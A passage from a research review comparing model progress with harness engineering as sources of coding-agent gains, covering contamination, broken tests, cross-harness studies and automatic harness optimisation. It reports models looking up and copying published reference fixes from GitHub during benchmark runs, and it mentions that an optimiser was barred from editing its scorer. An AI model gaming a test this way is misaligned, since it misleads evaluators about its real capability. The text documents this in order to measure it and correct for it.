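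METR's series holds the harness only roughly constant. METR runs models in its own fairly simple harnesses rather than commercial products, and with version 1.1 it changed its evaluation software and enlarged the task suite. It then re-estimated earlier models, which is better than joining old and new results, but the trend still measures how models perform in METR's harnesses.

The two scales differ widely on how much Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5. The score in mini-SWE-agent rose by less than 2 points at Vals AI, while METR's time horizon more than doubled. Some of this difference may be noise, because both horizon estimates are uncertain. But a benchmark made mostly of tasks that take a person less than an hour will show little of any improvement on tasks that take a day. Measuring adaptation by benchmark score and new models by time horizon would therefore make adaptation look far weaker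 than it is.

### How quickly successors arrive

Anthropic released the four Opus models in the SWE Atlas series over eight months, in August, November, February and April. A team that always switched to the newest model had two or three months to develop notes and rules for it before the next one arrived. An adaptation that takes half a year to be worth the effort would have to work with at least two later models.

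Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Because the index mixes tests run in different harnesses, it shows roughly how fast successive models have improved but not how much of the gain came from the models alone.

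### What a successor's gain includes

Even in a fixed harness, the gain from a successor model includes the effects of everything its developer did to the weights before release, including practice with tools in a training harness. Vals AI observes that the models that do well in mini-SWE-agent are good at searching and editing files with standard commands. Harness engineers may have been the first to work out a useful checking routine. If a later model has learned that routine, its benefit counts as a gain from the model when tested in a minimal harness.

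The gain also includes anything the successor learned from usage data during training, which counts here towards the new model. The fixed-harness series therefore measures how much better an agent gets when its owner changes only the model. It can't show how much better the successor would have been if nobody had used its predecessors, so rapid model progress doesn't imply that deployment contributes little.

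### Published fixes and memorised ones

Tasks taken from public projects cause a more serious problem because their fixes are published. A newer model may look up the fixes during a test, or may have been trained on more of them than its predecessor was. Either would raise its score without making it better at programming.

Raghavendra and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in 2026 because of contamination. They add that Anthropic screened several SWE-bench variants for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspect tasks when it reported results for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

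That is about 82 tasks out of 500, which makes the latest scores hard to take at face value. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks at Vals AI, so it passed at least 67 of the 82, even though their tests reject some valid fixes. A strong model might infer the expected details from the project's conventions, remember the published fix, or look it up. Vals AI runs its tests in isolated sandboxes but doesn't mention blocking web access, and Liu and Han found that most of their early runs fetched the real fix when they could.

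Researchers have measured how looking up solutions affects scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark, as much as many new models gain over their predecessors. The paper also cites a separate repair project, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes.

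Blocking the network doesn't prevent a model from reproducing memorised solutions, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. For SWE Atlas, engineers wrote new task descriptions and removed the projects' histories from the test environment. Raghavendra and colleagues then compared successful answers with the reference solutions. In refactoring, where the right answer is fairly constrained, the overlap in added lines averaged 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. In test writing it was around 0.1. Reproducing whole solutions from memory would have given values close to 1. The comparison can't detect a model that has memorised the idea of a fix but writes different code to implement it. Together with the gains on METR's tasks, though, it makes it unlikely that memorisation explains all the progress.

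### Broken tests and saturated benchmarks

Defective tests, by contrast, usually hide progress. One SWE-Bench Pro task asked for a list of installed Mac applications. Agents that followed the instructions reported a program as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample", which the instructions didn't specify. A model can't pass such a task by programming better. OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken.

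Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks in the public set and repaired or removed 480. Many repairs narrowed test scripts that ran far more of a project than needed, or fixed how the grader read the results, so 480 is not a count of tasks that had been giving wrong grades. To check a rewritten instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution implemented the new text, and the team kept the change only if the hidden tests passed. Some repairs changed scores sharply. Every agent setup in the audit had failed 18 of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

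On the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, with 642 tasks and the network closed, Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4%. In May 2026, Siegel had put the top scores on SWE-Bench Pro in the high 50s. Attributing the whole rise of about 40 points in a few months to new models would wrongly include the effect of new instructions, repaired graders and the removal of 89 tasks. Measuring the new models' contribution requires running the older models on the repaired tasks as well.

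Vals AI has stopped running SWE-bench Verified on new models because the scores have saturated. Saturation makes gains from adaptation as hard to measure as gains from new models. If Opus 5 fails 3% of tasks, notes or a better harness that prevented half of those failures would add 1.5 points, less than the spread Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8%, so it had room to gain 10 points from a richer harness.

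Dan and colleagues set aside 51 of their hardest tasks for this reason. Opus 5 fails one of them, but the weakest system they tested, Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, solves 52.9%, which leaves plenty of room to measure adaptation in smaller and cheaper models.

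## The same model tested in different harnesses

Some researchers think the harness matters about as much as the model. Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) concluded this in *ISO-Bench*, which tested agents on making existing software run faster. Gundlach and colleagues write that it can make "nearly as much sense" to ask which harness an agent runs in as which model it uses. If they are right, a team could gain about as much by switching harnesses as by waiting for the next model.

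Researchers keep the model fixed and run it in several harnesses on the same tasks. The gaps they find between harnesses range from less than 1 percentage point to more than 50. These gaps show what a team could gain or lose by switching harnesses today, but not whether harnesses are improving over time.

### A regression that favours the harness

Gundlach and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on benchmarks in programming, web browsing, research and other work. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The leaderboard typically runs a model in two harnesses per benchmark, one built for that benchmark and a general-purpose one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Switching from the general-purpose harness to the specialised one produced the savings of up to a hundredfold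 at equal accuracy.

To compare the influence of models and harnesses, they ran a regression in three steps:

1. They converted each accuracy score to logits and predicted it from the logarithm of the cost and from the benchmark. This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, which means that cost and benchmark accounted for about 52% of the variation.
2. They added an indicator for each model and noted how much the adjusted R² rose.
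3. They removed the model indicators, added an indicator for each harness instead, and noted the rise again.

The rise was larger for harnesses than for models. The benchmark had to be added first because most harnesses appear on only one benchmark. Otherwise, a harness used only on an easy benchmark would have looked good just because the benchmark was easy. Adding models and harnesses in either order gave similar results, because the two overlapped little.

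However, the procedure favors harnesses. A harness that appears on only one benchmark gets an effect specific to that benchmark, while each model gets one effect across all benchmarks. If a model is strong at programming and weak at web browsing, the regression treats it as average at both and leaves the real differences in the unexplained variation. The cost variable enters before the model indicators and may absorb some of the models' influence, since better models often cost more per token.

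Gundlach and colleagues call the analysis a first pass and point out other limits. They compared harnesses mostly with a single general-purpose baseline, and the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks and do worse on other work. They also assumed in their regression that a harness helps every model equally, but in their data the specialised harness for GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, helped some models and hurt others. The one for ScienceAgentBench helped every model.

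A comparison without specialised harnesses gave the opposite result. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes Exgentic, in which Bandel and colleagues tested five agent architectures with five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the agents to any benchmark. In their closed-source comparison, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the architecture did. Gundlach and colleagues' result may therefore reflect the value of building a harness for a particular kind of task more than the value of harnesses in general.

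### Repairing a broken connection

One of the largest performance gaps in this literature comes from an agent that could not submit its work properly. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness for everyday computer tasks, on 350 real GitHub issues in eight groups of programming languages. They connected it to the benchmark in two ways, using the model GLM 5.1 both times.

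With the "bare" adapter, the model had to write its patch as text in the exact format the benchmark required. A wrong line number or a missing final line break made a patch unusable, and 69.1% of the patches could not be applied to the code. With the full adapter, the model edited the project's files using tools, and the test software generated the patch by comparing the files before and after. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply. The resolve rate, averaged over three runs, was 19.3% with the bare adapter and 71.2% with the full one.

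Repair could account for roughly 42 points of this 52-point gain. About 108 of the 350 bare patches could be applied, and 68 of those (63%) solved the issue. If the unusable patches had solved issues at the same rate, fixing the format alone would have raised the score to about 62%. The true share may be lower, because hard issues tend to need long patches, which are easier to get wrong.

A company whose product had this fault would gain a great deal by fixing it, and the fix would count as in-deployment adaptation, but the company could make that gain only once. The result is little evidence of how much a team could gain by improving a harness that already works. Zheng and colleagues present it as a check that their main experiment was sound.

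### Commercial products against simple loops

Most of the other evidence comes from working harnesses. In February 2026 METR checked whether its simple harnesses were making models look weaker than they are in commercial products. Many people suspected they were, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex and optimised them for their own models.

METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between Claude Code and ReAct, both running Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe, both running GPT-5. ReAct is METR's simplest harness, a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Triframe, its other harness, adds an adviser that suggests a strategy, several copies of the model that propose actions, and several more that rate the proposals. METR compared the harnesses by bootstrapping, which means it resampled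 the results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%.

METR compared each commercial product with the better of METR's own harnesses for that model, which in preliminary measurements was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result, because the horizon barely changed when METR gave Claude Code four times its original budget of 8 million tokens.

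The products may still help, for two reasons. First, METR used the general GPT-5 model, not GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better. METR doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would equal about four months of model progress at the recent pace. Second, the products are designed for work with a person present. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered further help although there was no user. A developer watching might have stepped in during one Claude Code run, in which Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end and submitted a poor solution without trying another approach.

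### Model gaps and harness gaps in the same experiment

Three studies ran each of their models in each of their harnesses, so the gaps between models and between harnesses can be compared on the same tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested three models in seven harnesses, using the full adapter. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) built MicroPerf-Bench from web applications that they slowed down by inserting known design faults. An agent's score is the percentage of the lost speed that it recovers.

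The table shows the gap in score between the best and worst harness with the same model, and between the best and worst model in the same harness. Each range runs from the smallest gap to the largest, in points.

| Study | Harnesses × models | Gap between harnesses | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 × 3 | 10.2 to 24.3 | 17.8 to 33.0 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 0.9 to 7.5 | 6.1 to 12.5 |
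| Zhang, Guan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3.7 to 7.6 | 10.8 to 16.0 |

The gaps between models are larger than the gaps between harnesses in all three studies, even in the one that compared more than twice as many harnesses as models. The ranges depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Zheng and colleagues included Qwen 3.6-flash, a small and cheap model, and both kinds of gap would shrink without it. An automatic method had tuned their seventh harness on the test tasks, but leaving that harness out doesn't change the ranges.

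Dan and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with Pi and OpenCode, two harnesses that add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Only one of the six comparisons between pairs of harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was statistically significant: Kimi K3 solved 11 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenCode. Some of that difference came from an installation problem. Both harnesses supplied a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used, and the resulting crashes made Kimi K3 fail five tasks in Pi and two in OpenCode.

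Dan and colleagues also broke down the variation in whether a run succeeded. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task. The model explained about nine times as much of the variation as the harness, but neither could make much difference on a benchmark where most scores were above 90%.

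MicroPerf-Bench has no such ceiling, since the best combination of model and harness scored only 42.0 out of 100. Zhang, Guan and colleagues ran three models in each of OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code, three times on each of 65 tasks, or 1,755 runs in total. Averaged over the harnesses, GLM-5.2 scored 12.7 points more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was highly significant. Averaged over the models, the largest gap between two harnesses was 3.3 points, and no gap between harnesses was significant. Some gaps were larger for single models. Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 31.8 in OpenCode.

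*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a similar test, in which DeepSeek ran one checkpoint of its own model in eight harness configurations with the same decoding settings and tasks. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of long programming tasks (not the model of a similar name), and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On both benchmarks, the two highest scores came from the two harnesses that offered a single command-line tool, mini-SWE-agent and the "Minimal" mode of DeepSeek's own harness.

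DeepSeek concludes that the model works well in many harnesses, but its scores varied between harnesses by as much as 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest tested setting to the highest added about as much, 8.2 points on each benchmark. Replacing the previous model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, added 19.8 points on DeepSWE, more than twice the gap between harnesses, and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench, only slightly more than the gap. DeepSeek reports the model's main results in the harness where it scored highest on each benchmark, though for DeepSWE that harness, mini-SWE-agent, is also the official one. The model's 0.2-point lead over Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE is much smaller than the gap between harnesses.

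### What existing harnesses have in common

A harness could add more than the small gaps between current harnesses suggest. Most of these harnesses let the model read files, edit them and run commands, so they share the most important features. Comparing them can't measure the effect of a feature they all lack.

In nearly half of the 982 runs that scored zero on MicroPerf-Bench, the agent wrote working code that obeyed the rules but didn't make the application faster, usually because it had changed the wrong part. Zhang, Guan and colleagues then gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a profiling tool, which measures where an application spends its time. The average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, a larger gain than the gap between the best and worst harness for any of the three models.

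One of the tasks, a hotel-booking application with two faults, shows why. The application sent many small messages between services and had a slow path to a shared database. In two of three runs without the profiler, the agent read the code, blamed the messages and scored zero. With the profiler, it measured both faults, found that the database path was the main problem and fixed both, scoring 88.8. The evidence for the average gain is weak, because the researchers ran the agent with the profiler only once per task, and it did worse than without the profiler on two of the seven applications.

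### Similar accuracy at very different cost

Part of the disagreement disappears when accuracy and token use are considered separately. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap, equivalent to four tasks, was distinguishable from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

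Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, and the pattern was the same with both models. Failures in Goose mostly involved faulty reasoning. In OpenHands they came from poor checking or from running out of turns, and in OpenCode the agent often idled until time ran out. An agent that spends many turns doing nothing may still solve the task, so its resolve rate would not reflect the wasted tokens or the developer's wait.

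Other studies found smaller differences in cost. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running all 350 tasks cost $12 with GenericAgent, the cheapest harness, and $99 with ZeroClaw, the most expensive. Hermes Agent cost $36 and solved 81.7% of the tasks, more than ZeroClaw's 76.1%.

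Some of these differences come from how a harness handles the context. Providers charge less for input they have recently processed and cached, but the cache works only if the start of the prompt stays the same from one call to the next. With Qwen 3.6-flash, 97.4% of OpenClaw's input came from the cache, compared with 65.1% for nanobot, another open-source harness. Nanobot used 13 times as many uncached input tokens, cost twice as much and solved fewer tasks.

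Any study that records both cost and accuracy can test this explanation, and the evidence supports it well. Gundlach and colleagues found a hundredfold difference in price at equal accuracy, which is compatible with the small differences in accuracy found in the other studies. Harness work therefore looks more important in a forecast of the cost per solved task than in one of the resolve rate. Spending the savings on further attempts can also raise accuracy somewhat.

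### Weaker models depend more on the harness

In all three full grids, the gap between harnesses was smaller for the strongest model than for the weakest. Zheng and colleagues found a gap of 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, their weakest model, and 10.2 points for each of the other two. Nanobot trailed the best harness by 10.3 points with Qwen and 2.1 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Dan and colleagues also found their largest gap with their weakest model, Inkling.

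The ceiling on resolve rates alone could produce this pattern, but on the logit scale the gap for Qwen 3.6-flash is still about twice as large as the gaps for the other two models (0.99 compared with 0.47 and 0.58). The contrast is weaker for Dan and colleagues' models. Inkling's gap is more than four times as large as Kimi K3's in points, but the gaps are 0.72 and 0.57 in logits.

A plausible reason is that a strong model can make up for a poor harness. If the harness has no search tool, the model can write a search command. If an edit fails, it can notice the error and try another method, while a weaker model may repeat the failed edit until it runs out of turns. If this is right, new models will reduce the value of existing harness work, and this effect would appear as a negative interaction in the grid of four scores.

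The present data can't establish that, because the models come from different companies and differ in much more than strength. A weak model may have been trained less on the tool formats a particular harness uses. A better test would follow one company's models through several releases in the same set of harnesses. The few results of this kind are mixed. A richer harness helped Claude Sonnet 4 less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, but Claude Code added about 3 points to both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on SWE Atlas.

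Rodionov gives a reason to think that strong models will continue to need some help. The study used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, and compared a general agent built on Codex with one written specially for these games. The specialised agent was given no additional rules and only organised the work differently, but it still did better when both agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2026. Part of its advantage came from restarting a game after a loss, which the general agent had already been told in writing to do. When Rodionov made the controlling program restart the game automatically, the general agent recovered about 34 to 60% of the difference. A strong model can thus fail to use the right information in its context reliably, in which case a few lines of code work better than an instruction.

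### Tasks that favour one harness over another

The best harness can also depend on the work. ISO-Bench contains 54 tasks from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models for many users at once. In each task the agent has to remove a bottleneck that human engineers have already fixed. It succeeds if its version is about as fast as theirs or faster, and if a language model acting as judge finds that it changed the relevant code. Nangia and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and in a modified version of TRAE-Agent, an open-source harness from ByteDance:

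| | vLLM (39 tasks) | SGLang (15 tasks) | Both (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18 (46.2%) | 4 (26.7%) | 22 (40.7%) |
| TRAE-Agent | 11 (28.2%) | 12 (80.0%) | 23 (42.6%) |

Claude Code did better than TRAE-Agent on vLLM and much worse on SGLang. Over all 54 tasks the two harnesses were almost equal, so the total alone hides the effect of the harness. Nangia and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kinds of fixes the model produced in each harness. In Claude Code it tended to produce partial fixes or ones that differed from the engineers' solution, while in TRAE-Agent it tended to find the same solution as the engineers. The engineers' approach succeeded more often on SGLang than on vLLM.

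The reversal is based on few tasks. Seven tasks out of 39 could be luck, although eight out of 15 is harder to dismiss. A single model judged the results, and nobody had checked its verdicts against those of human experts, but the reversal remains when speed is the only measure of success. The experiment therefore supports the claim that harness effects differ between projects. It is weak evidence for the broader claim that the harness matters as much as the model, because only TRAE-Agent ran with two models, and its totals were 23 tasks with Sonnet 4.5 and 20 with GPT-5.

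Rodionov tested the influence of task type more directly by changing one instruction in an agent and running it on different tasks. The new instruction encouraged the model to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and a program then restarted it with a reminder of the goal. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and went in both directions. The agent also used more tokens with the new instruction, so the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect extra work.

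An agent playing a game with unknown rules can get stuck on a wrong idea at many points, so pausing to reconsider may help more there than in a code repair task with clear error messages. A coding agent's gain from a harness on one benchmark may therefore not carry over to a team's own project. Testing several harnesses on several kinds of task would show how common this is, but few studies have enough tasks of each kind.

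### Models trained in one harness and used in another

A model may depend on the harness it was trained in. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) examined four open models with 30 to 32 billion parameters that other groups had fine-tuned for software work. Two of them, SWE-Lego and Nebius, were trained on recordings of agents working in OpenHands. To run the models in other harnesses, the researchers built a layer that translates between a harness and a model. This layer allowed Claude Code, which normally works only with Anthropic's models, to send requests to an open model.

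The Nebius model solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, 46.0% in Claude Code, 35.8% in OpenCode and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a range of 29 points. SWE-Lego's score fell further, from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format SWE-Lego uses for tool calls. As a result, most attempts contained no usable action.

Thangarajah and colleagues also tested the models from which the other groups had started. Subtracting those scores gives the gain from fine-tuning in each harness, in points:

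| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 23.6 | 21.0 | −10.0 | 29.6 |
| Nebius | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| SERA | 25.2 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 21.5 | 27.6 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

In OpenHands, all four models gained between 21 and 26 points. In the other harnesses, the results ranged from a loss of 10 points to a gain of almost 30. The Nebius model's gain from training was about a quarter as large in mini-SWE-agent as in OpenHands.

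Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the losses to fine-tuning, because the original models' scores varied less between harnesses. They did vary by fewer percentage points, but they were also lower to begin with. Qwen3-32B, the starting point for three of the four fine-tuned models, fell from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent, keeping about a quarter of its score. SWE-Lego kept about 70% of its score after the same move, and its training improved its mini-SWE-agent score more than its OpenHands score. Some of the losses therefore come from harnesses that are difficult for any small model. The comparison is also imperfect because the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are published figures, while nearly all the others come from the team's own runs.

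According to Thangarajah and colleagues, a model trained in one harness largely learns a way of planning, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. They report that fine-tuning a model on a small set of planned solutions, recorded in a single harness, improved its results in several others. Training on a mix of formats may not be enough to make a model perform well across harnesses. Nex-N1 was trained on recordings in many formats and did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but its score fell by about half in OpenCode and by more than two thirds in mini-SWE-agent.

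DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model, was also trained on a variety of tools and formats, and it lost at most 8.7 points between harnesses. DeepSeek credits the varied training but didn't test a version trained in only one harness, so the model's size or general strength could also be responsible.

### Training the model and the harness together

A company that owns both the model and the harness can train the model inside the harness, as Cursor does with Composer, and can change the harness to suit the model. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gains from doing this with Claude and Claude Code. They found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Outside companies could not easily match such an advantage, because they can't train Claude in their own harnesses. Their products might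 even get worse if a new Claude model is fitted more closely to Claude Code.

If joint training gives a model a home advantage, switching from another harness to its developer's should help that model more, or hurt it less, than it does other models. Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek's harness with DeepSeek's own model and two others. Compared with Hermes Agent, the best harness for all three, DeepSeek's harness scored 5.2 points lower with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 4.0 lower with GLM 5.1 and 6.0 lower with Qwen 3.6-flash. The drop for DeepSeek's model falls between the other two, so there is no sign of a home advantage. METR's result with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also suggests none, although METR tested no other company's model there for comparison.

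These tests can't rule out joint training as a source of gains in other products, because DeepSeek deliberately trained its model for many harnesses. DeepSeek says it plans to design the model and harness more closely together, and it has already tried this with one mode of its harness, in which a lead agent creates teammates, gives them tasks and exchanges messages with them. It trained the model for this mode using reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing the task, delegating and communicating, and avoiding delays.

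On ProgramBench, a benchmark of large programming tasks, the team mode succeeded in 30.0% of attempts with an eight-hour limit, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. On another benchmark, with a 20-hour limit, the team mode scored 32.9% and the single agent 28.2%. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary. The team and the single agent had the same time limit, but the team worked in parallel and so may have used far more computation.

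It is also unclear how much of this gain came from the model and how much from the harness. The model was trained specifically for the team mode and might have used it badly without that training. Separating the two effects would require testing a version of the model without the teamwork training, both alone and in a team. DeepSeek could run that test, but only Anthropic could run the equivalent one for Claude and Claude Code, because outsiders have no version of Claude that differs only in whether it was trained inside the product.

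## Harness changes over time, by hand and by automatic optimisation

A team can update its harness without changing its model, and new harness releases arrive far more often than new models. Alibaba's open-source harness Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week in its first 201 days, counting preview builds, while the code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. If each release made the agent slightly better, the gains could add up to as much as the gain from a new model. Testing this requires running old and new versions of one harness with the same model.

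### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3. They hosted the model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server so that no provider could change its weights during the study. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of ten minutes per task, for a total of 3,500 runs.

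The resolve rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with a mean of 30.5% and no clear trend across releases. One of the highest scores came from v0.0.14, among the earliest releases tested. The rank correlation between release order and resolve rate was 0.208 (*p* = 0.23), where 1 would mean every release beat the one before it.

Token use did rise with newer releases, with a correlation of 0.743. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used about 668,000. Ben Sghaier and colleagues call this "nearly double", but the increase is 71%. The opening prompt grew by about 8%, mostly because of longer instructions and tool descriptions, and the newer releases took 18% more turns. Because the harness sends the whole history to the model at every turn, the effects of a longer prompt and extra turns on token use multiply.

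Some of the increase came from single releases. Version 0.1.5 appeared one day after v0.1.4 and also solved 26% of tasks, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both changes passed the project's 300 or more automatic tests, which check whether the software runs correctly. The tests don't measure how many benchmark tasks the agent solves or how many tokens it uses, so the developers could release a worse version without noticing.

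### Which parts of the harness caused trouble

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also assigned each code change to one of ten parts of the harness and checked which parts' changes coincided with better or worse results. They identify the provider layer, which formats requests to the model and interprets its replies, and context management as risky. Releases that mostly added code to the provider layer tended to solve fewer tasks than the release before (a correlation of −0.336), while adding code to context management was associated with higher token use. They found no such pattern for security or for the parts that let users extend the harness, and they recommend those as safer places to make changes.

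This part of the study adds little support for the idea that code directly between the harness and the model is easy to break, though the idea is plausible. Ten parts, nine measures of change and three outcomes allow up to 270 correlations, of which about 13 would reach *p* < 0.05 by chance. The paper lists five in its analysis of whole releases and six in its analysis of changes from one release to the next. It describes a correction for multiple tests, but the *p*-values it reports match uncorrected ones.

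The same caution applies to the kinds of work in each release. Releases with more new features had higher resolve rates (a correlation of 0.438), but this is weak evidence that the features helped. The resolve rate correlated most strongly with the ratio of bug reports to feature requests from users (0.546), and that ratio can hardly make an agent better at fixing bugs.

### What the release study could have missed

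The two runs of each release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues take this to confirm that the differences between releases come from the harness, but the remaining disagreement gives each release's score a standard error of about 2.5 points. With that error, the highest and lowest scores among 35 identical releases would typically be about 10 points apart. The observed gap was 16 points, so some releases probably did differ, but much of the variation is noise.

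A steady rise of less than roughly 5 to 7 points over the whole series might also easily have fallen short of statistical significance. A rise of about 2 points a month, the rate at which Anthropic's models improved in mini-SWE-agent, would have added around 10 points and would probably have been detected. The result is therefore evidence that this product's harness did not improve as fast as new models do, but it doesn't rule out slower improvement.

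The results may also depend on the model. Qwen3-Next activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, and it solved under a third of the tasks. A stronger model might make better use of new tools or cope better with a longer prompt. Qwen Code's developers may have tuned later releases for newer Qwen models, in which case an experiment with an older one would understate the improvement. A ten-minute limit could also disadvantage releases that take more turns.

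Many releases also included changes that can't raise a SWE-bench score. The largest change in the series, at over 14,000 added lines, let other programs exchange data with Qwen Code as a continuous stream. Another translated the interface into other languages. Barbaste and colleagues observed similar priorities when they compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026. Codex's developers, for example, had copied the names of Claude Code's hooks (points at which a user's own code can run) and added a tool for importing Claude Code's sessions and settings. Barbaste and colleagues think safety, recovery from errors, cost control and extensibility distinguish a commercial harness from a 100-line one more than the ability to complete tasks does. A company may have good reasons to install such updates even if the resolve rate doesn't change.

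### How automatic optimisation works

Qwen Code's developers didn't select releases by benchmark score. Automatic optimisers do, by repeating a loop:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, often several times each.
2. A language model reads the records of those attempts and looks for the causes of failure.
3. A language model edits the harness, for instance by rewriting an instruction or adding a tool.
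4. The agent attempts the tasks again, and the optimiser keeps the edit if the score has improved.

The methods differ mainly in what they can edit. GEPA rewrites prompts, using a model's written comments on earlier runs to produce variants and keeping the ones that score better. Meta Harness has a coding agent edit the harness's code, and gives the agent the code, scores and run records of earlier candidates.

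*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that could change seven kinds of harness component, each stored in its own files so that it could undo one edit without losing the others. For every edit, the editing model had to record the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and those it might break. After the next round of runs, the system compared these predictions with the results and reversed edits that hadn't worked. The editing model couldn't change the scoring program, the choice of model or the reasoning budget, because changing any of these would have been an easy way to raise the score.

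The experiment started from a harness with a single command-line tool and used GPT-5.4 to attempt the tasks, analyse the failures and edit the harness. Over ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The hand-built Codex harness scored 71.9%. The gain of 7.3 points is about two thirds of the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the Terminus 2 harness. But 77.0% is the best score from ten rounds on the same tasks that guided the edits, so it includes some luck and some fitting to those tasks.

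### Which edits helped

To find out where the gain came from, Lin and colleagues put one component at a time from the finished harness into the starting one:

| Component added alone | What the optimiser had written | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 12 lessons about cases that are easy to get wrong | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A 1,364-line command tool that points out hints in nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
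| Middleware | Code that forces a check before the agent finishes | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 |

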